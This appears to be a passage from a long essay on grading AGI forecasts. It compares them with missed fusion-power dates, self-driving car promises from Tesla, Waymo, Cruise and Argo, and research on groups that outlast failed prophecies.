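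That revises the official forecast by roughly a year, though it still fits the range in his 2025 talk. He changed the date without redefining the milestone. AI will probably not meet the full description by early 2027, but the forecast looks much better now than when Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance.

If Anthropic misses its date, it could also attribute the miss to a deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability, after several months in which he thought AI had advanced "drastically fast". If companies do slow down, that will be a real cause of delay, but the sentence in which Anthropic gave its date did not make it conditional on companies keeping their pace. Anthropic could also be tempted to claim success when a system meets only part of the description. Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful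 AI could do, but a system that did so and still needed people to run most of its developer's research would not fit his description.

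## Judging a date that keeps moving: fusion power as a comparison

Physicists have been moving the date for fusion power since the 1950s, while Anthropic has so far moved its date for powerful AI once, by about a year. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and nobody has yet built a power station that runs on it. People who doubt AGI forecasts often cite the joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. A reporter tried and failed to trace the joke for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. It was already familiar by 1986, when a conference panel heard that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away".

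In the joke, the expected wait for fusion stays the same however many years pass, and anyone can check this against dated forecasts. If this is true of fusion, and AGI is like fusion, a forecast of AGI in ten years is almost no evidence of when it will arrive.

### Seventy years of forecasts

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades" (quoted by Gateway House). TIME reported this as useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. TIME's reading is fair, because Bhabha also said that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever. Taken alone, though, the quoted prediction was only of a controlled release of fusion energy, which experimental machines did achieve in the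 1990s. When a journalist at the next conference asked Bhabha how long it would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

Bhabha did not revise his date, but later forecasters gave later ones. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that forecast about 250 fusion plants in Europe within twenty years. In 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. A 2005 book on fusion estimated that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years, and its 2012 edition repeated the 30-year estimate.

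A graph of forecasts can show the year each was made along the bottom and the date it predicted up the side. If every forecast gives the same date, the line through the points is flat. A slope of one means the predicted date moves a year later for every year that passes, so the wait never gets shorter. With a slope between zero and one, the date still moves later, but the wait gets shorter.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date named | Wait in years |
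|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Controlled fusion energy | 1975 | 20 |
| 1960 | 250 plants in Europe | 1980 | 20 |
| 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1976 | US demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
| 2005 | Power on the grid | 2035 | 30 |
| 2012 | Power on the grid | 2042 | 30 |
| 2021 | US pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

From the first row to the last, the predicted date moved 65 years later over 66 years, a slope of almost one. The slope is this close to one partly by luck, because these are well-known or convenient examples and a pilot plant is much smaller than 250 power stations. The physicist Peter Turchi recalls that, during his 60 years in the field, the promised wait was always about as long as the research had already been going on, so it grew from ten years to twenty and then thirty. By his account, the predicted date moved two years later for each year that passed, a slope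 of two.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 with estimates of how far off fusion was. They fitted one straight line to forecasts of a first demonstration plant and another to forecasts of commercial power. The predicted wait shrank by about 2.5 years per decade for demonstration and 4.3 for commercial power, which correspond to slopes of 0.75 and 0.57 on the graph described above. The points are so scattered that neither slope is statistically distinguishable from one (p = 0.21 and 0.17).

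About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts, reasoning that people repeat a number they believe. One comes from a book written to refute the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, and they recorded it as a 50-year forecast. Without the jokes, the slope for commercial power drops to about 0.4, though the scatter is still too wide to support a conclusion.

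A curve fits the data better than a straight line. It puts the wait for a demonstration plant at 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 years in 2003, 27.8 years in 2013 and 17.8 years in 2023. The forecast date therefore moved from about 2012 to 2031, then to 2041, and then stayed there. It slipped faster than the joke implies in the 1990s, about as fast in the 2000s, and not at all in the 2010s. The result for the 2010s is the least certain, because the end of a fitted curve depends on a few points, and many of the recent ones are company targets or government plans.

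Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, fitted straight lines to a similar collection and concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. Straight lines are a poor guide here. The two that Takeda and colleagues fitted, if extended far enough, put the first commercial plant in about 2100 and the first demonstration plant five years later, though the demonstration plant should come first. Rafelski and Steinmetz favor rival approaches to fusion. They mock other people's "prophecies" but also say they would be surprised if no reactor of another kind were running before 2039.

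### The 1976 plan and the missing money

Fusion researchers often answer the joke by saying that the dates depended on money that never came. The best evidence for this is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Its planners set out five levels of effort, called Logics, because others would decide the budget. At the lowest level, a practical fusion system "might never be built". Moderate growth in funding would produce a demonstration reactor early in the 21st century. An aggressive program, the reference case, would do so in 1998, an accelerated one in the early to mid-1990s, and a maximum effort in about 1990.

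The reference case would cost about $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars. The slower program would cost more, $16.2 billion, because the government would have to run the laboratories for longer.

Congress did not fund either program. *History of Prime Movers* puts average US spending between 2000 and 2012 at $300 million to $400 million a year. Even the slower program called for $600 million to $855 million a year between 2000 and 2005, in dollars worth more than twice as much. In 1995 Congress gave the fusion energy program 40% less than the energy department had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

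This unmet-conditions defence is much better than Herbert Simon's, because the planners stated the condition, with figures, before anyone knew whether Congress would meet it. The 1998 date therefore doesn't count as a failed forecast, but the planners don't deserve credit for it either, because nobody knows whether the money would have been enough. They had said that the date would depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding, and three years later government auditors reported in GAO's *Fusion* that "formidable physics and engineering problems remain".

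*History of Prime Movers* defends fusion by arguing that it would probably have taken off by the turn of the century if it had received at least $30 billion a year from 1980. That is $600 billion over twenty years, many times the cost of the 1976 plan even after inflation. The defence therefore implies that the plan's dates were far too early for the funding the plan proposed. Nor does a lack of funding excuse the forecasts by Bhabha and Rose, which, as reported, did not specify a budget.

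### ITER and the ignition shot

ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 nations are building in France, did get money, about $22 billion according to *History of Prime Movers*. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. Later schedules moved it to 2019 and then to 2025. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research begins in 2034. The start has therefore slipped eighteen years in eighteen years, a slope of one, although the 2034 milestone is more demanding because the machine will be more complete by then. Full operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, has slipped more slowly, from 2035 to 2039. ITER shows that a funded fusion date can slip as steadily as an unfunded one. It doesn't show that money is useless, since an international project with dozens of funders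 spends it slowly.

The National Ignition Facility in California also reached its milestone late. It fires lasers into a small container, producing X-rays that crush a pellet of fuel. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022), written just before the facility reached its milestone, counted about five years of delay in building the facility and another ten in raising fusion energy to 67% of the laser energy. In December 2022, a shot delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first time any laboratory had got more energy out of fusion than it had put into the target.

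The shot generated no electricity. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to produce 2.05 megajoules of light, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the energy drawn. A power station would have to repeat the shot at least once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz report that no laser of this energy can do that yet. The government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons. The advance from 67% to 154% was scientifically important, but it was only a little more than a doubling, and a power station needs a far larger increase.

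Magnetic machines, which most fusion forecasts are about, have not got that far. Their record is still the one the JET reactor in Britain set in 1997, when it produced fusion power equal to 63% of the heating power.

### The companies' dates

Private companies have promised to go faster. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, expects them all to fail and lists some target dates that have already passed. Helion was to break even by 2017. Tri Alpha was to have a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Lockheed said in 2014 that it would have a prototype in five years and a commercial application within ten.

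Helion, which is backed by Sam Altman, has since changed its goal as well as its date. It first said that its Polaris prototype might demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined, but the term is in common use and the new goal is plainly easier.

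Helion's first commercial plant was to begin producing electricity by 2028. On its website, the company now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Neuhauser, Heatmap, 2026) reports that Helion expects full power by the end of 2030. The site had always allowed for a ramp-up period before the plant reached 50 megawatts, though. Investors do not seem to have minded the change. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion's latest funding round had grown to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026).

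Most other companies' target dates have not yet arrived. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in August 2026 that its demonstration machine was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Its head expects to supply the grid in the early 2030s. According to an industry survey, about 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*).

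### How far AGI resembles fusion

For most of their history, AGI forecasts kept moving later, as fusion forecasts did. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good moved his predicted date from 1978 to about 1994. That is about two years later for each year that passed, which is Turchi's slope of two. AI Impacts found that public predictions from before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, which implies a slope of about one.

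The way fusion researchers measure progress provides a better argument for the analogy. They multiply the density of the plasma by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. The fuel keeps itself burning once this *triple product* reaches a value fixed by physics, and between the 1960s and the 1990s researchers raised it by a factor of thousands. Yet Rafelski and Steinmetz argue that the burn is the easier part. A plant also has to capture the energy of very fast neutrons and use the neutrons to make its own tritium. A large plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, while the laboratories licensed to store it typically hold 10 to 100 grams. A field can make rapid, measurable progress towards a necessary condition and still be decades from its goal.

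AI benchmarks could mislead in the same way. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Unlike fusion researchers, AI researchers have no theory for working out what score is enough. They also don't agree on the end point. A meter can show whether a fusion plant supplies more electricity than it uses, whatever Helion calls its goal, but no comparable instrument can show whether a system is AGI.

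Recent AGI forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. In five years, the average Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to about five, so the predicted date moved about forty years earlier, a slope of about minus eight on the graph. Even in the 2010s, their best decade, fusion forecasts only stopped receding. Metaculus forecasters could be wrong, but their mistake would not be repeatedly pushing the date back.

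AI companies also earn revenue while they work toward AGI. Fusion companies raised $14.24 billion in six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), but none of them yet sells fusion electricity. Three AI companies alone reached annualized revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025. This revenue makes AI research much less vulnerable to the kind of cut that Congress made in 1995, but it doesn't prove that AGI is close, because customers are paying for systems that are useful now. AI developers also learn faster, because they can train and test several models in a year, whereas ITER's builders will have waited decades to find out whether their design works.

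Fusion is also a biased choice of comparison, since people remember it for being late and rarely remember a technology for arriving roughly on time.

The joke therefore fits the AGI forecasts of the last century much better than those made since 2020, but it could fit again. In late 2026, the Metaculus estimate was April 2030. If the estimate in late 2031 is April 2035, the date will have moved five years in five years, as it would if the yearly chance of success were constant.

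## Judging a milestone that arrives late and in part: self-driving cars

Old promises about self-driving cars are harder to judge than those about fusion power. Nobody has built a fusion power station, so the old dates for one have clearly failed. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers, but they arrived years after most of the promised dates and serve only some places, so anyone grading those promises has to decide how much of each one has come true.

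### What the companies promised

In September 2012 California's governor signed a law on driverless cars at Google's headquarters. At the signing, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology, which set a deadline of autumn 2017. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, told a TED audience that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

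Carmakers and ride-hailing firms soon named dates too. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 people whose forecasts failed, and the recent ones cluster most around self-driving cars. Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade. Mark Fields, the head of Ford, promised cars without pedals on the streets by 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing firm Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. None of these predictions came true on time. Keenable chose these forecasts because they had failed, so the list can't show what share of all self-driving forecasts failed.

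In 2015, Elon Musk thought Tesla was two years from a car that could drive itself in any condition and on any road (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*).

### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale in 2014 that sorts these claims into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
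|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
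| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the car drives. A car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2 if its driver has to stay awake and ready for one. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes a debate over whether Tesla's system is now "effectively" Level 4, in which one reader proposed "Level 2++".

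Musk's 2015 claim described Level 5. Waymo and Tesla have since used similar words for less capable systems. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, calls its miles "fully autonomous", but its cars are at Level 4 and carry passengers only within areas it has mapped and tested. Tesla began selling a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, but customer-owned cars are still at Level 2. The company later added "(Supervised)" to the name. In China it now calls the package "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on Tesla's December 2026 shareholder meeting. About 1.7 million people worldwide pay for the package.

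### Waymo narrowed the claim

In March 2016 Urmson told an audience in Texas that driverless cars might be three years away in some places and thirty in others, because the project would start where the weather was good and the roads were easy. In November 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that autonomy would always have some constraints. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, then added other cities one at a time.

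This looks more like clarification than redefinition. Brin had said that ordinary people would experience driverless cars, but not that they would do so everywhere. Urmson also described the narrower version a year and a half before Brin's deadline, when he could not know which version would come true. Brin's prediction came true on time if a ride with an employee behind the wheel counts, since Waymo began offering those to selected members of the public in April 2017. If the driver's seat has to be empty and the service open to anyone, the prediction came true three years late. Urmson's own prediction was not met by its date, because no sixteen-year-old in 2019 could rely on driverless cars instead of a licence.

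Waymo was also far too optimistic about the size of its service. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over their first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. It now provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), which is about 70,000 a day, or 7% of the planned capacity.

The rides appear to be safe. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current system is. Even if he is right, the current system would have to be several times more dangerous than the earlier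 ones to be less safe than human drivers.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, despite their low crash rate. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes Waymo's milder description, "recent freeway construction zone encounters". After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

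Waymo had also paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and brought them back gradually from late July. Someone judging whether driverless cars could take passengers on California freeways would therefore have said yes in April 2026, no in June and no again in December. Because a partly reached milestone can be partly reversed, any grade needs to include the date it applies to.

Reimer also objects to the word "autonomous", because remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble. Under the SAE standard, a car can still be at Level 4 if remote staff advise it but don't drive it. But his objection matters for a forecast about labor, such as one that robotaxis will need no human workers.

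### Tesla renewed the date

Musk has given a new date almost every year. These are some of the main ones.

| When he said it | What he expected | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as "a generalized solution" | 2019 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 |
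| July 2020 | The basic functionality for Level 5 | 2020 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a human | 2021 |
| April 2022 | Driving ability equal to or better than a human's | 2022 |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | 2023 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 |
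| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving that works everywhere on Earth | 2027 |

None of the ten predictions due by the end of 2025 came true on time. The one for 2026 has less than a month left and will almost certainly fail too, since Tesla runs cars without a supervisor in only eight cities. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was "99% confident" about 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

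The first and last rows describe much the same milestone. Its predicted date moved ten years later over eleven years, a slope of about 0.9, close to that of the fusion joke. A fusion forecaster can defend such a slope by saying that the yearly chance of success is constant and low, but Musk's predicted waits were too short for that defense. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in a thousand. Anyone who started with that estimate should have cut it drastically long before the tenth miss, and Musk usually sounded much surer than 50%. In February 2019 he said he was certain that the car would be "feature complete" that year.

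Elon Musk has admitted that his predictions for self-driving cars tend to be too early. In July 2023 he said he had been wrong before and might be again, and in October 2024 he called himself "a little optimistic with time frames". But a forecaster who knows that his dates are usually too early should choose a later one before announcing it.

In October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars by the middle of 2027. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the date as "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) notes that this was slightly sooner than the end of next year, the company's standard answer for the past decade. At the December meeting, minutes after making his worldwide promise, Musk was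 more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. He said Tesla would sell "a few" that month. One reason for the small number, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), is that Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let an owner do it isn't finished.

The promise for 2027 also leaves open whether a system "works" in a country where it is illegal. In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve the supervised version in February. In December he was still hoping for approval across the European Union and in China that month. If regulators take this long to approve a system with a driver, they seem unlikely to all approve one without a driver by the end of 2027.

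Tesla's current robotaxi service resembles Waymo's on a smaller scale. Its robotaxis carry passengers without a supervisor in limited areas of eight cities in Texas and Florida, and with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Tesla figures reported in 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), they had driven 10 million driverless miles by December 2026 and had injured nobody between 22 January and 18 October. That is a promising start, but Waymo's safety figures rest on 27 times as many miles. Tesla has narrowed its service much as Waymo has, while Musk has kept making the wider claim.

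### Argo AI and Cruise closed

Ford backed its 2021 date with a billion-dollar investment in Argo AI, a self-driving company in Pittsburgh. In April 2020 it moved the date to 2022, citing the pandemic. The outside-shock defence was reasonable here, but Ford missed the new date too. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen, the other main investor, shut Argo down, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

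General Motors planned to start a robotaxi service in a dense city in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Cruise postponed the launch that July and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and dragged her about twenty feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

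Closing a project is a much clearer response than renewing a date, because it costs money and leaves no promise to defend. But it can still be a mistake, and Waymo's growth since 2022 suggests that useful robotaxis were closer than Ford's exit implied. However, Farley's claim was about profit, which the number of rides doesn't measure.

### Grading one prediction twice

At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Musk said that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla 'robotaxis' in 2020* records that he excluded places where regulators had not approved them. Digital Trends reported that he expected to launch only in certain areas. A strict criterion would require more than a million Teslas to be carrying passengers without supervision by the end of 2020, while a loose one would require only a few such cars in a single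 city. The table adds two even weaker readings.

| What has to be true | By the end of 2020 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million Teslas carry passengers without supervision | No | No; Texas had registered 1,958 |
| A few Teslas carry passengers in one city with no supervisor in the car | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| A few Teslas carry paying passengers with a Tesla employee aboard | No | Yes, since June 2025 |
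| More than a million Teslas need only new software to become robotaxis | It seemed possible | No, for cars with the 2019 computer |

The last reading is the most generous, and Musk encouraged it by saying that an over-the-air update would be enough to activate the fleet. The event's centerpiece was a new computer for the cars. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports Tesla's claim that it was about seven times as powerful as its nearest competitor. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with this computer cannot support unsupervised driving, as a shareholder noted in a question quoted by Lambert. A judge who had marked the prediction correct in 2020 because of the hardware would therefore have had to reverse that decision.

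Musk had stated the regulatory condition in advance, which counts in his favor, but regulators were not the reason he missed the date. Waymo opened its driverless service in Arizona in October 2020, so at least one state allowed driverless cars. Tesla had no car that could drive without supervision.

On the loose criterion, Musk's prediction took 81 months to come true instead of at most 20, so he was wrong by a factor of four, as Herbert Simon was about chess. On the strict criterion, the cars Tesla has registered in Texas amount to 0.2% of the promised fleet, and not all of them are carrying passengers.

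The strict criterion is fairer for this prediction. Musk was speaking to investors, who would have seen a million cars as a large business and a few dozen as an experiment. The loose criterion is better for grading his critics. Tesla's cars began carrying passengers without a supervisor in January 2026, so anyone who said they never would was wrong.

Hudson Labs, which sells research tools to investors, graded 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla since 2019. Its grades include "Yes (qualified)" and "Partly" as well as yes and no, and it records when each outcome happened. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, but "partly" could mean 0.2% or 90%. A judge can avoid this ambiguity by recording how late the milestone was and how much of it arrived. Another option is to give each kind of driverless service its own date from the start, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does in his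 yearly scorecard.

### Who paid for the misses

Missed dates have not visibly hurt Tesla's share price. The company was worth about $1.68 trillion on the day Musk made his promise for 2027. That doesn't prove shareholders believe his dates, since they may also be paying for Tesla's cars, batteries and planned robots, but it does show that a decade of misses hasn't driven them away. Reimer told Sataua that "under-promising and over-delivering always wins", but Tesla's investors have done very well from a company that over-promised and under-delivered.

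Courts have also been lenient about Musk's forecasts. Investors sued in 2023, claiming he had misled them about when self-driving would arrive. A judge dismissed the case the next year because she considered his statements puffery, or vague corporate optimism. Jalopnik reports that Tesla's lawyers similarly called the self-driving part of one product merely aspirational, though some customers had paid more than $10,000 for the product. The vagueness that makes a forecast hard to grade can therefore also protect it in court. Claims about what a car already contains are easier to test, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed California buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's statements about its hardware.

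Those buyers have borne much of the cost. Before Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, shareholders voted on questions for the company, and one about free upgrades for cars with the 2019 computer ranked fifth. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions.

Argo and Cruise were more exposed because each depended on carmakers that could stop paying. Tesla sells both cars and the unfinished software, so its customers fund the work while they wait. Waymo also missed dates and had little revenue for years, but its parent company, Alphabet, had plenty of money and kept funding it. Funding is a better explanation than forecast accuracy for which companies survived, since Tesla's Elon Musk has the worst forecasting record of the group.

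Regulators punished conduct on the road more than missed dates. In two orders unrelated to any forecast, California acted against Cruise after a crash and a misleading account of it, and against Waymo after its cars entered construction zones.

The effect of missed deadlines on public trust is harder to isolate. In 2019 about 71% of Americans were afraid of self-driving cars, up eight percentage points from 2017. Several deadlines had passed by then, but an Uber test car had also killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, which is a more likely reason for the increase.

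## What happens to groups after failed prophecies, and where the comparison with AI breaks

Tesla's investors have stayed through a decade of missed dates, and some critics of AI forecasts see something religious in that kind of loyalty. They are usually thinking of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), but later studies of failed prophecies mostly found something different, and archival work published in 2025 contradicts the book's own account. In the book, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that a small group near Chicago, which had expected a catastrophic flood, held on to its beliefs and began looking for converts when no flood came. If people generally behaved like this, there would be no reason to expect AI forecasters to learn from a missed date.

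### The flood of 21 December 1954

The group's leader was Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, who believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's student health center, and his wife, Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

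In the book's account, the group made little effort to recruit anyone before the date and turned away most reporters. Early on the 21st, after the saucers had failed to come, Martin reported a new message saying that God had called off the flood because her followers had spread so much light. The group then contacted the newspapers itself, and the psychologists took this as the start of a campaign for converts.

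Their explanation became the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot comfortably accept that it was false. He can reduce the discomfort by persuading other people, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The psychologists expected this only under five conditions:

1. The believer holds the belief deeply, and it affects what she does.
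2. She has acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and she recognizes this.
5. Other believers support her.

After a prophecy fails, a believer who is alone will usually give up the belief, but one who is with fellow believers may keep it and start recruiting. The psychologists thought the same process could explain several historical movements, and hinted that it explained the spread of early Christianity.

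### What Festinger's papers contain

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and 1950s UFO magazines. Kelly argues that the group recruited before the predicted date and dissolved after it, and that the observers helped produce the behavior they reported.

The evidence of early recruiting is strong. In May 1954 a magazine published Charles Laughead's report of a message telling its recipient, almost certainly Martin, to gather people and tell them the saucers were coming. That August he sent a warning about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, none of them seems to have printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the same magazine, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. In the researchers' notes, Martin says that her job until the flood was to gather recruits.

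*When Prophecy Fails* also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots. The book places this in the period of little recruiting. On 18 December, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites his visit as an example of how much energy the group was putting into winning converts.

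Some of Kelly's evidence is less convincing because several of the notes he quotes date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive once. The psychologists could say that this disappointment set off the recruiting, but that explanation can't account for the letters and articles from the spring and summer.

The observers' influence is the most damaging part of the case. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was God's favorite son. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. When Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help, Laughead answered that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory, went back inside, and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin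 "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. Her message said that the flood had been called off.

Another observer, Liz Williams, had told the group about an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin treated it as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, so nobody can know what the others would have done without them.

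Kelly also accuses the psychologists of knowing that their central claims were false. Their papers show that they left a great deal of interference out of the book, but this is weaker evidence of what they believed, since people who interfere with a study can still believe its result.

The group did not last. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found no leader and no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, and her later followers compiled 24 books of her teachings. The books contain no defense of the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

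The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. According to the 1956 book, the Laugheads were waiting in May 1955 for another saucer, which a different medium had predicted. Kelly accepts that the Laugheads and Martin kept believing in aliens and psychic messages, but answers that only belief in the specific prophecy counts, since the psychologists never thought that a failed date for Christ's return should have made people give up Christianity.

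That answer is fair as a reply to the book, but it understates Martin's mistake. She gave up the flood prediction but kept trusting the kind of message it came from, even though the failure was strong evidence that such messages were unreliable. Laughead's later comment, "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", isn't quite a retraction either.

### How often groups survive

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden soon looked for the same pattern in a Pentecostal church that expected nuclear war. Melton (1985) retells their findings in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. A few hours after they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered that they had. They reread the prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. They made no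 extra effort to recruit. Kelly cites this study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, but in Melton's account the members' conviction survived, at least for the weeks they were observed.

In *When the Bombs Drop*, Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins set out to replicate the 1956 study with a Baha'i sect whose leader had predicted nuclear war for 29 April 1980. They joined shortly before the date and followed the members for eight months. By Kelly's summary, the failure left the sect smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. He reports a similar effect on recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses, an organization that has survived several failed predictions of the end. Joseph Zygmunt found that they recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg found that a prophecy for 1975 damaged recruiting in the Netherlands.

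The Millerites are the best-known group to survive a failed prophecy. William Miller, an American student of the Bible, expected Christ to return in 1843 and then in 1844. After the final date, 22 October 1844, passed, he wrote, "I confess my error". Most of his roughly 50,000 followers still expected Christ soon. Some set new dates, such as 1854, but fewer people accepted each one. Hiram Edson, a local leader in New York State, kept Miller's date but reinterpreted the event. He decided that on 22 October Christ had entered an inner sanctuary in heaven instead of coming to earth. This explanation outlasted the new dates, and the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of it.

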